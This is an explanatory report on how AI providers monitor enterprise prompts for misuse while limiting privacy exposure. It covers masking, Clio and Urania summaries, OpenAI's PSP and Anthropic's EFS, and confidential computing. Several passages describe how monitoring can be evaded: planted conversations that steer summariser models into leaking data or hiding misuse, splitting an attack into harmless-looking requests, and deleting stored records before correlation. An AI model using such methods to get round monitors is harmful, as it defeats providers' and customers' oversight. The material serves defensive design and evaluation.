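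The order covered consumer accounts, ChatGPT's Team plan and ordinary API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with ZDR. An accounting firm that used the API on default terms and had promised its clients deletion within 30 days could therefore have broken that promise through no fault of its own. OpenAI said it kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

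OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep the data it had already preserved. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Lawyers and experts for OpenAI's opponents could then examine conversations whose users had no part in the case.

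A provider can reduce the damage from a court order to preserve data by asking the court to limit the order to particular dates, products or accounts. It should keep its misuse reviewers from accessing the preserved copies, tell affected customers if the court allows it, and restart deletion as soon as the order ends. Customers can protect themselves by promising their own clients that data will be deleted "unless the law requires otherwise".

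### What an intruder could take

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems. The agents found a way in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached sales, human-resources and IT systems. There they could see meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal Slack messages, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026). The intrusion also exposed some customers' contact and account details.

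Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the agents' activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. It also said that the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, or Anthropic's source code or model weights. This supports keeping retained prompts separate from ordinary business systems. However, an intrusion into those systems is weak evidence of how well the prompts would withstand a direct attack.

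The intrusion also suggests a risk in how reviewers discuss their work. If a reviewer describes a client's merger to a colleague on Slack, the detail leaves the protected store and ends up in the kind of system the agents reached. Reviewers should keep their notes inside the review tool, where the same access rules and deletion dates apply.

A criminal with stolen contact details could also send the IT firm a convincing notice that its account has been flagged and ask for the hospital's emails as proof of innocence. Providers should therefore accept appeals and evidence only through the customer's logged-in account, and say so in every genuine notice.

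A provider that sends flagged samples to an outside moderation company depends on that company's security. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that people had gained unauthorised access to its Claude Mythos Preview model through a vendor's environment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. That incident involved a model rather than stored prompts, but flagged samples sent to a vendor carry a similar risk. The provider should require the moderation company to view samples on the provider's own system, so that the company doesn't hold a second copy that could be stolen.

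When Anthropic notifies a customer of a breach, it follows that customer's agreement and data processing addendum. If an intruder reaches retained prompts, customers will need to know which ones, so a useful notice would list the affected message IDs. The IT firm could match these against its own records and warn the hospital that day. A firm that had kept no IDs might have to warn all its clients.

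## Redacting or summarising material before a person reads it

Putting less in the copy prepared for review limits what a reviewer learns and what an intruder can steal. A provider can mask identifiers such as names and account numbers, replace the conversation with a machine-written summary or a few excerpts, or report only patterns across many conversations. Each of these methods can also remove the facts that would clear an innocent user.

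### How masking software works

Masking software uses a detection model to find the parts of a text that identify someone, then replaces them with labels. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download, looks for eight kinds of item: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, identifying dates such as birthdays, private web addresses, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

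de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, explain how it does this. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model estimates how likely it is to begin, continue or end one of the eight kinds of item, to be a complete item by itself, or to be ordinary text. That makes 33 possible labels. Choosing each label separately could produce an address that ends before it begins, so a second step finds the most likely sequence that makes sense as a whole. "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." then becomes "[person] lives at [address]."

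By default, every person gets the same label. In the hospital thread, the IT manager, the lawyer and the nurse would all become "[person]", so a reviewer couldn't tell whether the intruder took over the account of the person who authorised the work. Numbered labels such as "Person 1" solve this.

### How often masking fails

On OpenAI's main benchmark, a large collection of synthetic text in several languages, Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal data (its recall), and 94% of the text it masked was personal data (its precision). It did much worse on specialised text, both in OpenAI's own tests and in a separate evaluation, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026). The last column of the table shows how many of 50 identifiers the software would miss at each recall rate.

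| Test text | Tested by | Precision | Recall | Missed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General synthetic text (PII-Masking-300k) | OpenAI | 94% | 98% | 1 |
| Legal and medical questions | OpenAI | 41% | 80% | 10 |
| Customer support, English | Uppala | 46% | 84% | 8 |
| Finance, English | Uppala | 64% | 49% | 26 |
| Legal questions | Uppala | 31% | 81% | 9 |

The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable. OpenAI counted tokens, while Uppala counted an identifier as found only if the software marked its exact start and end, so a partly masked name was a miss. Precision was also low partly because, in the legal and medical questions, only details about the person asking counted as personal, so masking anybody else's name counted as an error.

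Redaction with 98% recall still misses at least one identifier in most long documents. If a document contains 50 identifiers and the errors are independent, the chance of masking all of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. At 80% recall, it is about 1 in 70,000.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again. If the 50 identifiers are ten names that appear five times each, and the model always catches or always misses a given name, the chance of masking everything rises to about 82%. But any name the model misses stays visible in all five places.

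In the earlier bank example, reviewers see 1,680 names a month in innocent items. Masking with 98% recall would reduce this to about 34, and with 80% recall to about 340. Either would be a big improvement, but the bank still couldn't promise its customers that reviewers never see a name.

Privacy Filter also detects some types of identifier better than others. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), a paper on a rival detector, found that it caught 99.4% of email addresses in one test. In Uppala's evaluation, it did worst on names and postal addresses, because they vary so much between cultures. In OpenAI's tests, recall fell to 63% when identifiers contained unusual spacing and to 67% when numbers were spelled out as words. Text pasted from old emails and spreadsheets often has such irregularities.

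Customers can improve these results by training the software on their own text. Using a tenth of the training examples from the legal and medical collection raised both precision and recall to 96%. A bank would first need a few authorised employees to label a set of its own emails, which would mean reading confidential material before the software could hide it from later reviewers.

Masking too much is also harmful because, as de Bourcy and colleagues warn, it can remove context that reviewers need, particularly in medical, legal, financial and human-resources work. If the software hides the names of the hospital and the IT firm, the reviewer can't check that one hired the other. The review tool could let the reviewer reveal those two names and leave everyone else's hidden.

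### What remains after the names are gone

Privacy Filter's categories don't cover company names, deal terms or business strategy, so it could leave nearly all of the merger memo intact. Suppose the bank used stricter software that removed every name, leaving this sentence: "We will offer $52 a share, 30% above Tuesday's close, for a listed payments company." A reviewer could work out that the shares closed at $40 on Tuesday and look up which payments company had that price. Removing the price would prevent this, but a general-purpose detector can't identify which ordinary facts in a memo are secret.

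People can also be identified without their names, and AI agents that search the web make this easier because they can quickly run searches that would take a curious reviewer hours. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used such agents to re-identify participants in a public set of Anthropic's interviews with professionals. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a later paper on the same threat, also combines anonymised text with web searches.

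Masking is good at preventing a reviewer from accidentally recognising someone, but much weaker against a reviewer who wants to identify them. It works better when the reviewer's workstation has no access to the web or outside AI tools.

### Reporting patterns with Clio

A provider can avoid showing staff any individual conversation by describing what large groups of conversations have in common. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this, and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

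1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then groups conversations with similar numbers.
3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
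5. A further model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.
6. The system arranges the remaining groups into broader categories for analysts to browse.

To test the privacy protections, Tamkin and colleagues had a language model look for private information at several stages of processing a sample of 5,000 conversations. They defined private information as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. The model found it in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions.

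In 2026, Anthropic commissioned specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the descriptions. They spent two weeks trying and couldn't, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases. Anthropic counts revealing a company's unannounced plans as a privacy failure, but the test used data only from individual users' accounts. It is therefore good evidence about consumer conversations but weak evidence about confidential business documents such as merger memos.

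Clio has weaker protections when Anthropic uses it to look for misuse. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that staff get no access to raw conversations and that Clio never analyses a specific customer's behaviour. But Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety investigations skip the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and that authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Those investigations also included some business traffic from Anthropic's API, but not traffic from trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. A customer should ask whether a promise about Clio covers general usage analysis, safety investigations or both.

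### An attack on Clio's summaries

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an outsider could make a system like Clio reveal private information by adding their own conversations. They attacked a local copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real chats from a public dataset. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the person's medical condition in up to 65% of cases, and were almost never wrong when they named one.

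The attack was less effective against Claude models and in larger datasets. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, but only 2% among 100,000. Anthropic considers such attacks impractical because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to add conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers now help design some studies, and that these researchers or their acquaintances could use what they know.

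If a provider keeps its misuse reports internal, an outsider can't read the leaked details. A bigger worry for human review is that a model checking another model's work can make the same mistakes. Clio's final privacy check approved all 163 of the leaking descriptions the researchers gave it, and more than half got the best possible privacy score, partly because they contained no names.

### Urania and differential privacy

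Urania, a system from Google researchers, limits leaks mathematically, so its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising private information. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, used differential privacy, which requires a report to be nearly as likely with any one conversation in the data as without it. If *M* is the system, *x* and *x′* are two datasets that differ by one conversation, and *E* is any set of possible reports, then:

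Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, including a conversation makes a given report at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ (delta).

Urania adds random noise when it groups conversations and estimates the size of each group. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a description using only the most common keywords. That second model never sees the conversations, so it can't copy a patient's name from them.

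The noise makes the reports much less informative. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's reports with those from a version without privacy protections. Urania's reports covered 72% of the unprotected version's topics at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The unprotected version described the group as "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania called it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

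The weakest setting also guarantees very little. The ε values for its separate steps add up to 17, so a report could be up to about 24 million times as likely with a conversation as without it. For the strongest setting, the total is 5 and the factor is about 150. These are worst-case limits, and the actual leakage may be far smaller. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania at ε = 25, 15% to 51% of the conditions they named were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, the attack was still fully accurate against one family of models.

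The guarantee also covers only one conversation at a time. An employee at the bank has about 420 interactions a month, which together could reveal much more about that employee than any single one.

### Why a pattern can't settle a case

A strong differential-privacy guarantee prevents a report from reliably revealing a single attack. Suppose a system with ε = 1 raised an alarm for 90% of single attacks and missed the other 10%. Without an attack, it could raise no alarm at most 2.7 times as often, or about 27% of the time, so it would raise a false alarm at least 73% of the time.

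Clio has a similar limitation because the bank's real cases are so rare, at about eight a month among 8.4 million interactions. If the system discarded groups of fewer than 50 conversations, those cases would either be dropped or end up in larger groups of innocent work. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

A group description can't clear someone of suspicion either. The engineer's conversation might be placed in a group called "Analyse malicious scripts during incident response", but so might a conversation from an intruder using the engineer's account. In Tamkin and colleagues' checks, about 3% of the conversations in a typical group didn't clearly belong to it. In a group of 500 conversations, that would be about 15, and the label wouldn't show which ones.

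Patterns are more useful for deciding where to look. Clio found many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and concluded they were being used together to produce spam. Anthropic said at the time that it took no automatic action based only on Clio's groups.

Clio can also reduce human review by revealing classifier errors. Tamkin and colleagues found groups of job applications and ordinary programming questions that the safety classifiers had wrongly flagged. Fixing one such error could spare people from reading thousands of CVs. The researchers estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. At that rate, analysing the bank's monthly traffic would have cost about $4,100, or more if its conversations were longer than the 1,000 tokens they assumed.

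### What a summary of one case leaves out

A summary of a single flagged conversation is more useful to a reviewer, but its mistakes can determine the reviewer's decision. Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 of Clio's individual summaries by hand and judged 96% accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. This bias makes false alarms harder to clear. A summary of the hospital thread, for example, could mention the attack script and omit the email asking the firm to investigate it.

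Summaries can also make conversations sound worse than they were. Anthropic warns that Clio's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", for example by turning legal guidance into "uncredentialed legal advice". Asking a model to name the problem in every conversation adds to this, because it will find one even when there is none. The prompt for a reviewer's summariser should therefore ask a neutral question, such as what the user was trying to do, and allow the answer that nothing was wrong.

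A model told to leave out private details may still include them. Annamalai and colleagues told Claude Haiku 3 to omit identifying information when summarising 100 invented medical conversations, but it mentioned the disease in 49 summaries and the person's gender in 53. Clio's 1.5% figure is much lower because it came from all kinds of conversations, most of which contained nothing private, and because a disease alone doesn't identify anybody. Newer models may do better, but reviewers of HR emails will probably still see a diagnosis in some summaries.

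Hostile text can also steer a summariser. In the same study, planted conversations changed what models from four families wrote, even though the system had its own instructions. One version of the attack produced descriptions that looked harmless but revealed the target's disease. The researchers were trying to extract secrets, but an attacker could plausibly use the same weakness to make misuse look innocent. This may be easier when the model summarises a single conversation, because the attacker may have written most of it. The hostile text could also come from someone else, such as the intruder whose script is in the hospital thread.

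A provider can reduce this risk by having the summariser choose from a fixed list of answers, which leaves less room for hidden instructions to change the wording. It can also show the reviewer the exact passage that triggered the classifier, rather than let the summariser pick an excerpt, since hostile text might steer the summariser towards a harmless paragraph.

### When to open more of the conversation

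A reviewer should open more text only when it could change the decision, and should never restrict a customer based on a summary alone. The following rule puts this into practice:

| What the reviewer sees | When the reviewer can clear the flag | When to open more |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, category and severity | The risk is low, the account has no pattern of flags, and the summary gives an innocent explanation | The risk is serious, or the summary is unclear |
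| Flagged passage and the user's request, with names masked | They explain the activity and agree with the summary | They contradict the summary, or a specific fact is missing |
| One masked name or one more document | It supplies the missing fact | The reviewer still can't rule out serious misuse |
| Full conversation | The complete context shows legitimate work | Ask the customer for evidence from outside the conversation |

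In the hospital case, the reviewer couldn't clear the flag using only the summary, because the account has several flags for attack code. The reviewer might need to see the hospital's name to compare it with the firm's contract, but not the nurse's.

Suppose reviewers at the bank's provider cleared 100 of the 168 innocent items each month from summaries and another 50 from excerpts, and read the remaining 18 in full. Suppose also that the summaries contained no names, each excerpt contained one and each full conversation contained ten. Even without masking, reviewers would see about 230 names a month, compared with 1,680 if they read every item in full.

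When a second reviewer checks a sample of cleared flags, the sample should include some that were cleared from summaries, and the second reviewer should read the original passages for those. If summaries left out misuse in 5% of such flags and the provider checked ten a month, it would have about a 40% chance of finding an example in the first month and a 95% chance within six months.

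## Monitoring that keeps content from the provider's staff

Masking limits what a reviewer learns, but the reviewer still works for the provider. After customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule, OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system in which the provider's software reads the stored conversations and the customer investigates whatever the software flags. The provider's staff normally don't read the conversations. OpenAI's system is called Private Safety Processing (PSP), and Anthropic's is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

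### What customers can use in December 2026

OpenAI offers PSP in two forms. A customer that already has ZDR can add PSP by setting up its own storage and meeting the technical requirements in a separate OpenAI guide. The other form, Private Retention, keeps encrypted content on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI can impose it for particular models. OpenAI's API documentation lists only three services that work with Private Retention (Chat Completions, Responses and Decisions), which leaves out image generation and live voice. OpenAI refers customers to Appendix A of its technical white paper for the details.

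A separate OpenAI product, Private Inference, is meant to protect prompts while the model processes them. OpenAI began testing it with a small group of customers on November 25. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company is still adding computing capacity and has given no date for general release. OpenAI hasn't published a price either, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

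EFS is in public beta for eligible customers. In September, Anthropic promised to support it in Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, but Pogorelec doesn't list either among the services in the beta. A bank whose staff mostly use the chat application should ask whether the beta covers it. On Bedrock, customer-held storage and keys were still only planned in the autumn. If a customer lets Bedrock send requests to other regions, AWS stores the retained copies in the region that handled each request.

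### Where the record goes and who gets the alert

The table compares the two forms of PSP with EFS when the customer has chosen to store the data itself.

| | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into storage | Prompts and responses; OpenAI's announcement names no trigger | Flagged content and a sample of requests | Prompts and responses, for a rolling period |
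| Where | Infrastructure the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure | The customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | Unclear from the API documentation | The customer |
| What reads it | OpenAI's software | OpenAI's software | Software run by Anthropic or the cloud host |
| What the provider's staff see | Category and severity | Category and severity | What the customer reports |
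| Who investigates | The customer | The customer, from its own records | The customer |
| How an appeal works | The customer chooses what to show OpenAI | The customer chooses what to show OpenAI | Anthropic's announcement describes no separate procedure |

OpenAI's descriptions of Private Retention leave it unclear who controls the encryption keys. In August, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to content on its infrastructure and that its staff would have no copy, but the current API documentation describes the logs only as encrypted. A customer should find out who controls the keys before accepting Private Retention, since OpenAI could open content encrypted with its own key.

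In EFS, Anthropic made customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review three separate options. A bank that moves the data to its own cloud account could therefore still be subject to human review, so it should confirm in writing that automated review is on.

### One attack in two conversations

Suppose an intruder has stolen the logins of two developers at the bank. On Monday, the intruder uses one login to ask about known weaknesses in a freight company's remote-access software. On Thursday, the intruder uses the other to ask how to keep a connection open after a restart and which security tools would detect it. OpenAI gave reporters a similar example, and The Next Web observed that each conversation on its own looks like ordinary research.

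Under ZDR with PSP, OpenAI's classifiers check Monday's request alone and flag nothing. The bank's storage receives a copy. On Thursday, the automated system checks the two conversations together and flags them as preparation for an intrusion. OpenAI's staff see something like "cyberattack, high", while the bank gets the full alert. The bank's security team finds both conversations in its own records, phones the developers and learns that neither of them wrote the prompts.

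EFS works in nearly the same way until the alert. Its software then creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The bank can collect the case from its storage or through an API and feed it into its existing security tools. Pogorelec reports that these cases contain no prompts or responses, so an analyst has to open the conversations separately. On Bedrock, AWS runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment. Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages.

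Private Retention could miss this attack because it stores only flagged content and a sample. If the sample were a random 10% of requests and Monday's single request raised no flag, there would be only a 10% chance that the system had stored it and could connect it with Thursday's. If the intruder had sent five unflagged requests on Monday, the chance of storing at least one would rise to about 41%. OpenAI doesn't give the sample's size in its API documentation, and it may use a better method than random sampling.

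An intruder could also spread the work across two customers' accounts. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Pogorelec. If part of such an operation ran through the bank's account and part through an insurer's, the software would have to compare records that the two customers control separately, a problem that a provider holding all the logs doesn't have. Neither company said in its announcement whether its software can make that comparison.

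### Software can read what staff cannot

凤凰网 describes the change as a move from promising not to look at customers' data to building systems that keep the company from seeing it. That fairly describes what the companies intend for their staff, but the companies' software still has to read the text. The table, based partly on how online services normally work, shows where the two stolen-login conversations would be readable.

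| Stage | Where the text is readable |
|---|---|
| The request arrives | At the edge of the provider's or cloud host's network |
| The model answers | In the memory of the model's servers |
| Classifiers check one request | In the provider's or cloud host's systems |
| The record sits in storage | Nowhere, unless someone uses the key |
| Software compares Monday with Thursday | In the memory of the monitoring system |
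| The bank investigates | On a security analyst's screen |
| The bank appeals or reports back | In whatever it decides to send |

The first stage may involve another company. For requests sent to its American and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt the connection inside the chosen region. A bank listing every company able to access its data should therefore check for companies other than the model's provider.

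A customer-controlled key keeps stolen files unreadable, but the monitoring software can still read the conversations because it needs to use the key. If the bank disabled the key after Monday, the software couldn't connect the two conversations. The key also offers little protection against an engineer who can change the monitoring software to copy out a conversation after decrypting it.

A customer using PSP or EFS could truthfully tell its clients that nobody at the provider reads their data, apart from the exceptions for suspected child abuse images and legal demands, but not that the provider has no access to it. Automated reading also counts as processing under the GDPR, so the bank's duties still apply.

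### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing can limit what that engineer could do. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to work on readable data, and someone with full control of the machine can usually copy it from memory. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts a protected area of memory and keeps the keys inside the chip, so the operating system and its administrators can't read it. Large AI models also need graphics chips with similar protection, because those chips do most of the computation.

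The customer still has to know that its data is going to such a machine and not an ordinary one. Remote attestation provides the evidence, typically in four steps:

1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software that the machine has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version.
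4. If both are right, the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only the protected environment can open it.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip is running a particular program in a particular configuration, but not that the program is safe. A program that sent every prompt to an OpenAI employee would pass attestation as long as its fingerprint was on the approved list. Somebody therefore has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the approved fingerprint. Apple, for instance, publishes the software for its Private Cloud Compute service so that outside researchers can examine it.

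Updates make inspection an ongoing job. A provider that changed its monitoring software every week would produce 52 new fingerprints a year, and few customers could check them all. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges for these designs. He leads the OpenAI team that builds them, so it's useful that he treats these challenges as open problems.

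Researchers have also defeated the hardware's protections. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow let them extract the secret keys that Intel chips used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. In 2025, TEE.fail described a device, built for under $1,000, that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers used it to recover secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, including some attestation keys.

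Manufacturers can stop many software attacks with updates, but Intel and AMD treat this kind of physical attack as out of scope. That is a serious limitation here, because the provider or its cloud host owns the building where the servers are. Confidential computing still greatly reduces the number of people who could read a prompt, because an employee would need to tamper with a machine in a guarded data centre, where otherwise a login might be enough.

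Private Inference uses confidential computing with attestation. The announcements of OpenAI's PSP and Anthropic's EFS mention neither, and both systems rely on customer storage, keys and limits on staff access. OpenAI presents Private Inference and ZDR with PSP as parts of one package, Private Intelligence. A bank that used both would need to ask whether the monitoring software also runs in an attested environment. If it didn't, the prompt would be less protected when the safety system read it later than when the model answered it.

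### Judging a false alarm without the text

A provider that sees only the label "cyberattack, high" can't distinguish the engineer helping the hospital from an intruder using the engineer's account, because both would trigger the same category, possibly all week. The evidence that the engineer's work is legitimate is in the emails, which the provider doesn't see.

The severity rating helps rank alerts but isn't enough to determine which are real. In the bank example, 168 innocent items and about 7 real ones pass both automated checks each month. Suppose the software rates 80% of the real ones and 10% of the innocent ones as high-severity. The provider would then see about 23 high-severity alerts, of which 6 would be real. If it suspended an account for each alert, about three-quarters of the suspensions would be mistakes.

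OpenAI responds that its staff can use the signal to decide whether enforcement is necessary, and that customers can share information to clarify legitimate work or to appeal. This is reasonable for an employee whose prompts belong entirely to the customer, but much less satisfactory for the IT firm, which may have no right to show OpenAI the hospital's emails. If so, the firm would have to choose between breaking its promise to the hospital and leaving the flag unanswered.

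The firm could avoid that choice if OpenAI accepted evidence from outside the conversation, such as a letter from the hospital confirming that it had hired the firm. OpenAI hasn't said in its announcement how long a customer has to respond or whether it suspends access in the meantime. A buyer should make sure the contract covers both points.

Withholding content also makes it harder to reduce future false alarms. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use EFS data to train its models or classifiers. This helps confidentiality, but Anthropic had expected the data retained under its 30-day rule to help it find and fix false positives. The bank could report that 168 of its 175 alerts were wrong, but Anthropic couldn't tell from that what caused the errors. The bank's security team could invent examples to reproduce the errors, but this would take time, and the examples might leave out the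 detail that caused them.

### When the customer is the attacker

Both systems work best when the customer wants to find the misuse, as the bank's security team would if a rogue employee asked for help with an attack. But if the customer is a small company set up to carry out attacks, the alert goes to the attackers and shows them what the software detected.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in August in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's position by offering EFS.

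OpenAI can at least act on the category and severity. It can also move a customer to Safety Retention, which lets OpenAI's staff read flagged content, but it must first notify the customer in writing. Honest customers need that warning, but it would also lead a criminal customer to stop using the account or behave well until the investigation ended. The evidence of earlier attacks would remain in the customer's own storage.

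Anthropic describes sending EFS flags directly to customers and does not mention a copy for its own staff. According to Abdullahi, customers report back after reviewing the flagged transcripts, but a criminal customer's report would be worthless. Anthropic's main protections against such a customer are the checks it makes before approval and the classifiers that block individual requests. A company could pass the checks and get past the classifiers by splitting an attack into harmless-looking parts.

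A customer that controls storage might also delete Monday's record before the software connects it with Thursday's. A provider could detect the gap by keeping a fingerprint of each record. At 32 bytes each, fingerprints for the bank's 8.4 million interactions would take up about 270 megabytes a month. Neither company mentioned such a check in its announcement. Customers should ask about it, since even a fingerprint is data the provider keeps under a "zero retention" agreement.

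### When somebody has stolen a login

The case for sending alerts to the customer is stronger when a login may have been stolen. Anthropic designed EFS to look for signs of stolen or leaked credentials, but the bank can check those signs far better. It knows whether the developer was on holiday, which laptop the request came from, and whether the same login also opened unusual files. A phone call could settle the matter in minutes without anybody reading the developer's other conversations.

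The advantage disappears if the intruder has an administrator's login, because the intruder could then read the alerts, close them and delete the stored conversations. The bank should send alerts to a system that uses separate logins, and store the records so that no single administrator can delete them early.

Alerts also help only if someone reads them, and according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank has people on duty at night, but a firm with one security specialist may not open a Friday evening alert until Monday, when a provider's reviewers might have caught the intruder sooner. Small firms should ask whether the provider will automatically block the account if nobody responds to a severe alert.

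### Who can check the detection rules

The provider writes the rules for what counts as suspicious. It has good reason to keep the details secret, because an attacker who knew them could work around them. But a customer that can't see the rules can't tell whether they miss most attacks or flag one team's ordinary work far more often than another's.

Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible but hard to verify. Neither company's announcement mentions an independent audit of its system. An auditor bound by confidentiality could inspect the rules and test them on invented attacks. Attestation could then help show that the provider was running the version the auditor inspected.

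Customers can also test the system from outside. With the provider's permission, the bank could plant 30 invented attacks, each split between two conversations. If the software caught 24, the bank could be 95% confident that the true detection rate for attacks of that kind was between about 61% and 92%. This would be much better evidence than a product description, though it wouldn't show how well the software handles methods the bank hadn't thought of.

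The list of alert categories also needs checking, because a category's name can reveal confidential information. If a provider used 20 categories and five severity levels, an alert could take only 100 forms, which leaves little room for a client's secrets. A category such as "chemical weapons" is vague enough to reveal almost nothing about a flagged conversation, but "merger" would reveal that the bank was discussing a deal. The contract should list the categories and require the provider to give notice before adding one.

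### Whether a court could reach the customer's copy

A court could order the bank to hand over its stored conversations. In an American civil case, a party generally has to produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and conversations in a storage account the bank controls would meet that test. Once the bank expects a lawsuit, it also has to stop deleting records that may be relevant.

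PSP or EFS can therefore create new legal exposure for a customer with ordinary ZDR. If the bank's in-house lawyer asks an assistant to summarise the merger memo, the bank's storage will now hold an extra copy of the memo, along with the summary. The bank could still claim privilege over both, but it would have to find the record and argue the point.

The US Justice Department now asks prosecutors to consider whether companies can reconstruct what their AI systems did, and stored conversations could help the bank do so. Gogia cautions that PSP detects misuse but isn't a full forensic record. The bank would probably also need logs of which files an AI agent opened and what it changed.

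Investigators could instead approach the companies that handle the data. Under ZDR with PSP, OpenAI should have no stored prompts to hand over, only alerts and other records about the account. Under Private Retention, however, the content is on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI allows human review if the law requires it. What investigators could read would then depend largely on who controls the keys, because a company that can't decrypt the content can hand over only encrypted files.

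The cloud host that stores the customer's copy could also receive a warrant. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American company may have to produce data it controls even if the data is in Frankfurt. The bank could limit what the host can reveal by keeping its own encryption key outside the host's systems. However, the monitoring software needs access to the key, so the bank should check whether the product supports a key held elsewhere.

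### Cost, detection and exposure

In ordinary retained-log review, the provider stores the conversations and pays the reviewers. With PSP or EFS, the customer takes over some of that work. Gogia thinks zero retention only moves the burden of investigating, rather than removing it.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS and says it leaves API prices and rate limits unchanged. Customers pay their cloud host for storage, reading and writing data, and moving data out of the account. If each of the bank's 8.4 million monthly interactions takes up roughly 50 kilobytes, a month's data comes to about 420 gigabytes. At Amazon's 2025 list prices for the United States, storing that data would cost about $10 a month and writing it about $42. Moving all of it out of Amazon's cloud once would cost about $38, but doing so every day would cost over $1,100 a month. Long documents could raise these figures considerably.

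The bank's own staff would probably cost more. If an analyst spends half an hour on each of 175 alerts a month, the work takes about 88 hours, or roughly $5,300 at $60 an hour. Anthropic's announcement includes praise from many large companies but no measurements of how much time the alerts take.

The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Ordinary retained-log review | PSP or EFS with customer storage | Evidence for the comparison |
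|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the customer | Little direct cost | Storage, data transfer and staff time | Anthropic lists the charges but no typical total |
| Attacks within one account | The provider can compare many requests | The software can do the same | No detection rates in either announcement |
| Attacks across several customers | The provider can compare all its logs | Unclear | Neither announcement covers it |
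| False alarms | A reviewer can read the context | The customer has to explain | No error rates in either announcement |
| Reading by the provider's staff | Flagged conversations | Normally none, with exceptions for images or legal demands | The companies' own descriptions |
| Reading by the customer's staff | Only if the customer also checks | Conversations behind the alerts | Depends on how the customer investigates |

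Without detection and error rates, we can't tell whether PSP or EFS is as safe as ordinary review. A provider could compare them fairly, without exposing anyone's secrets, by running both on the same invented conversations, some of them attacks and some innocent. It could then report how many of each kind its reviewers and its customers judged correctly.

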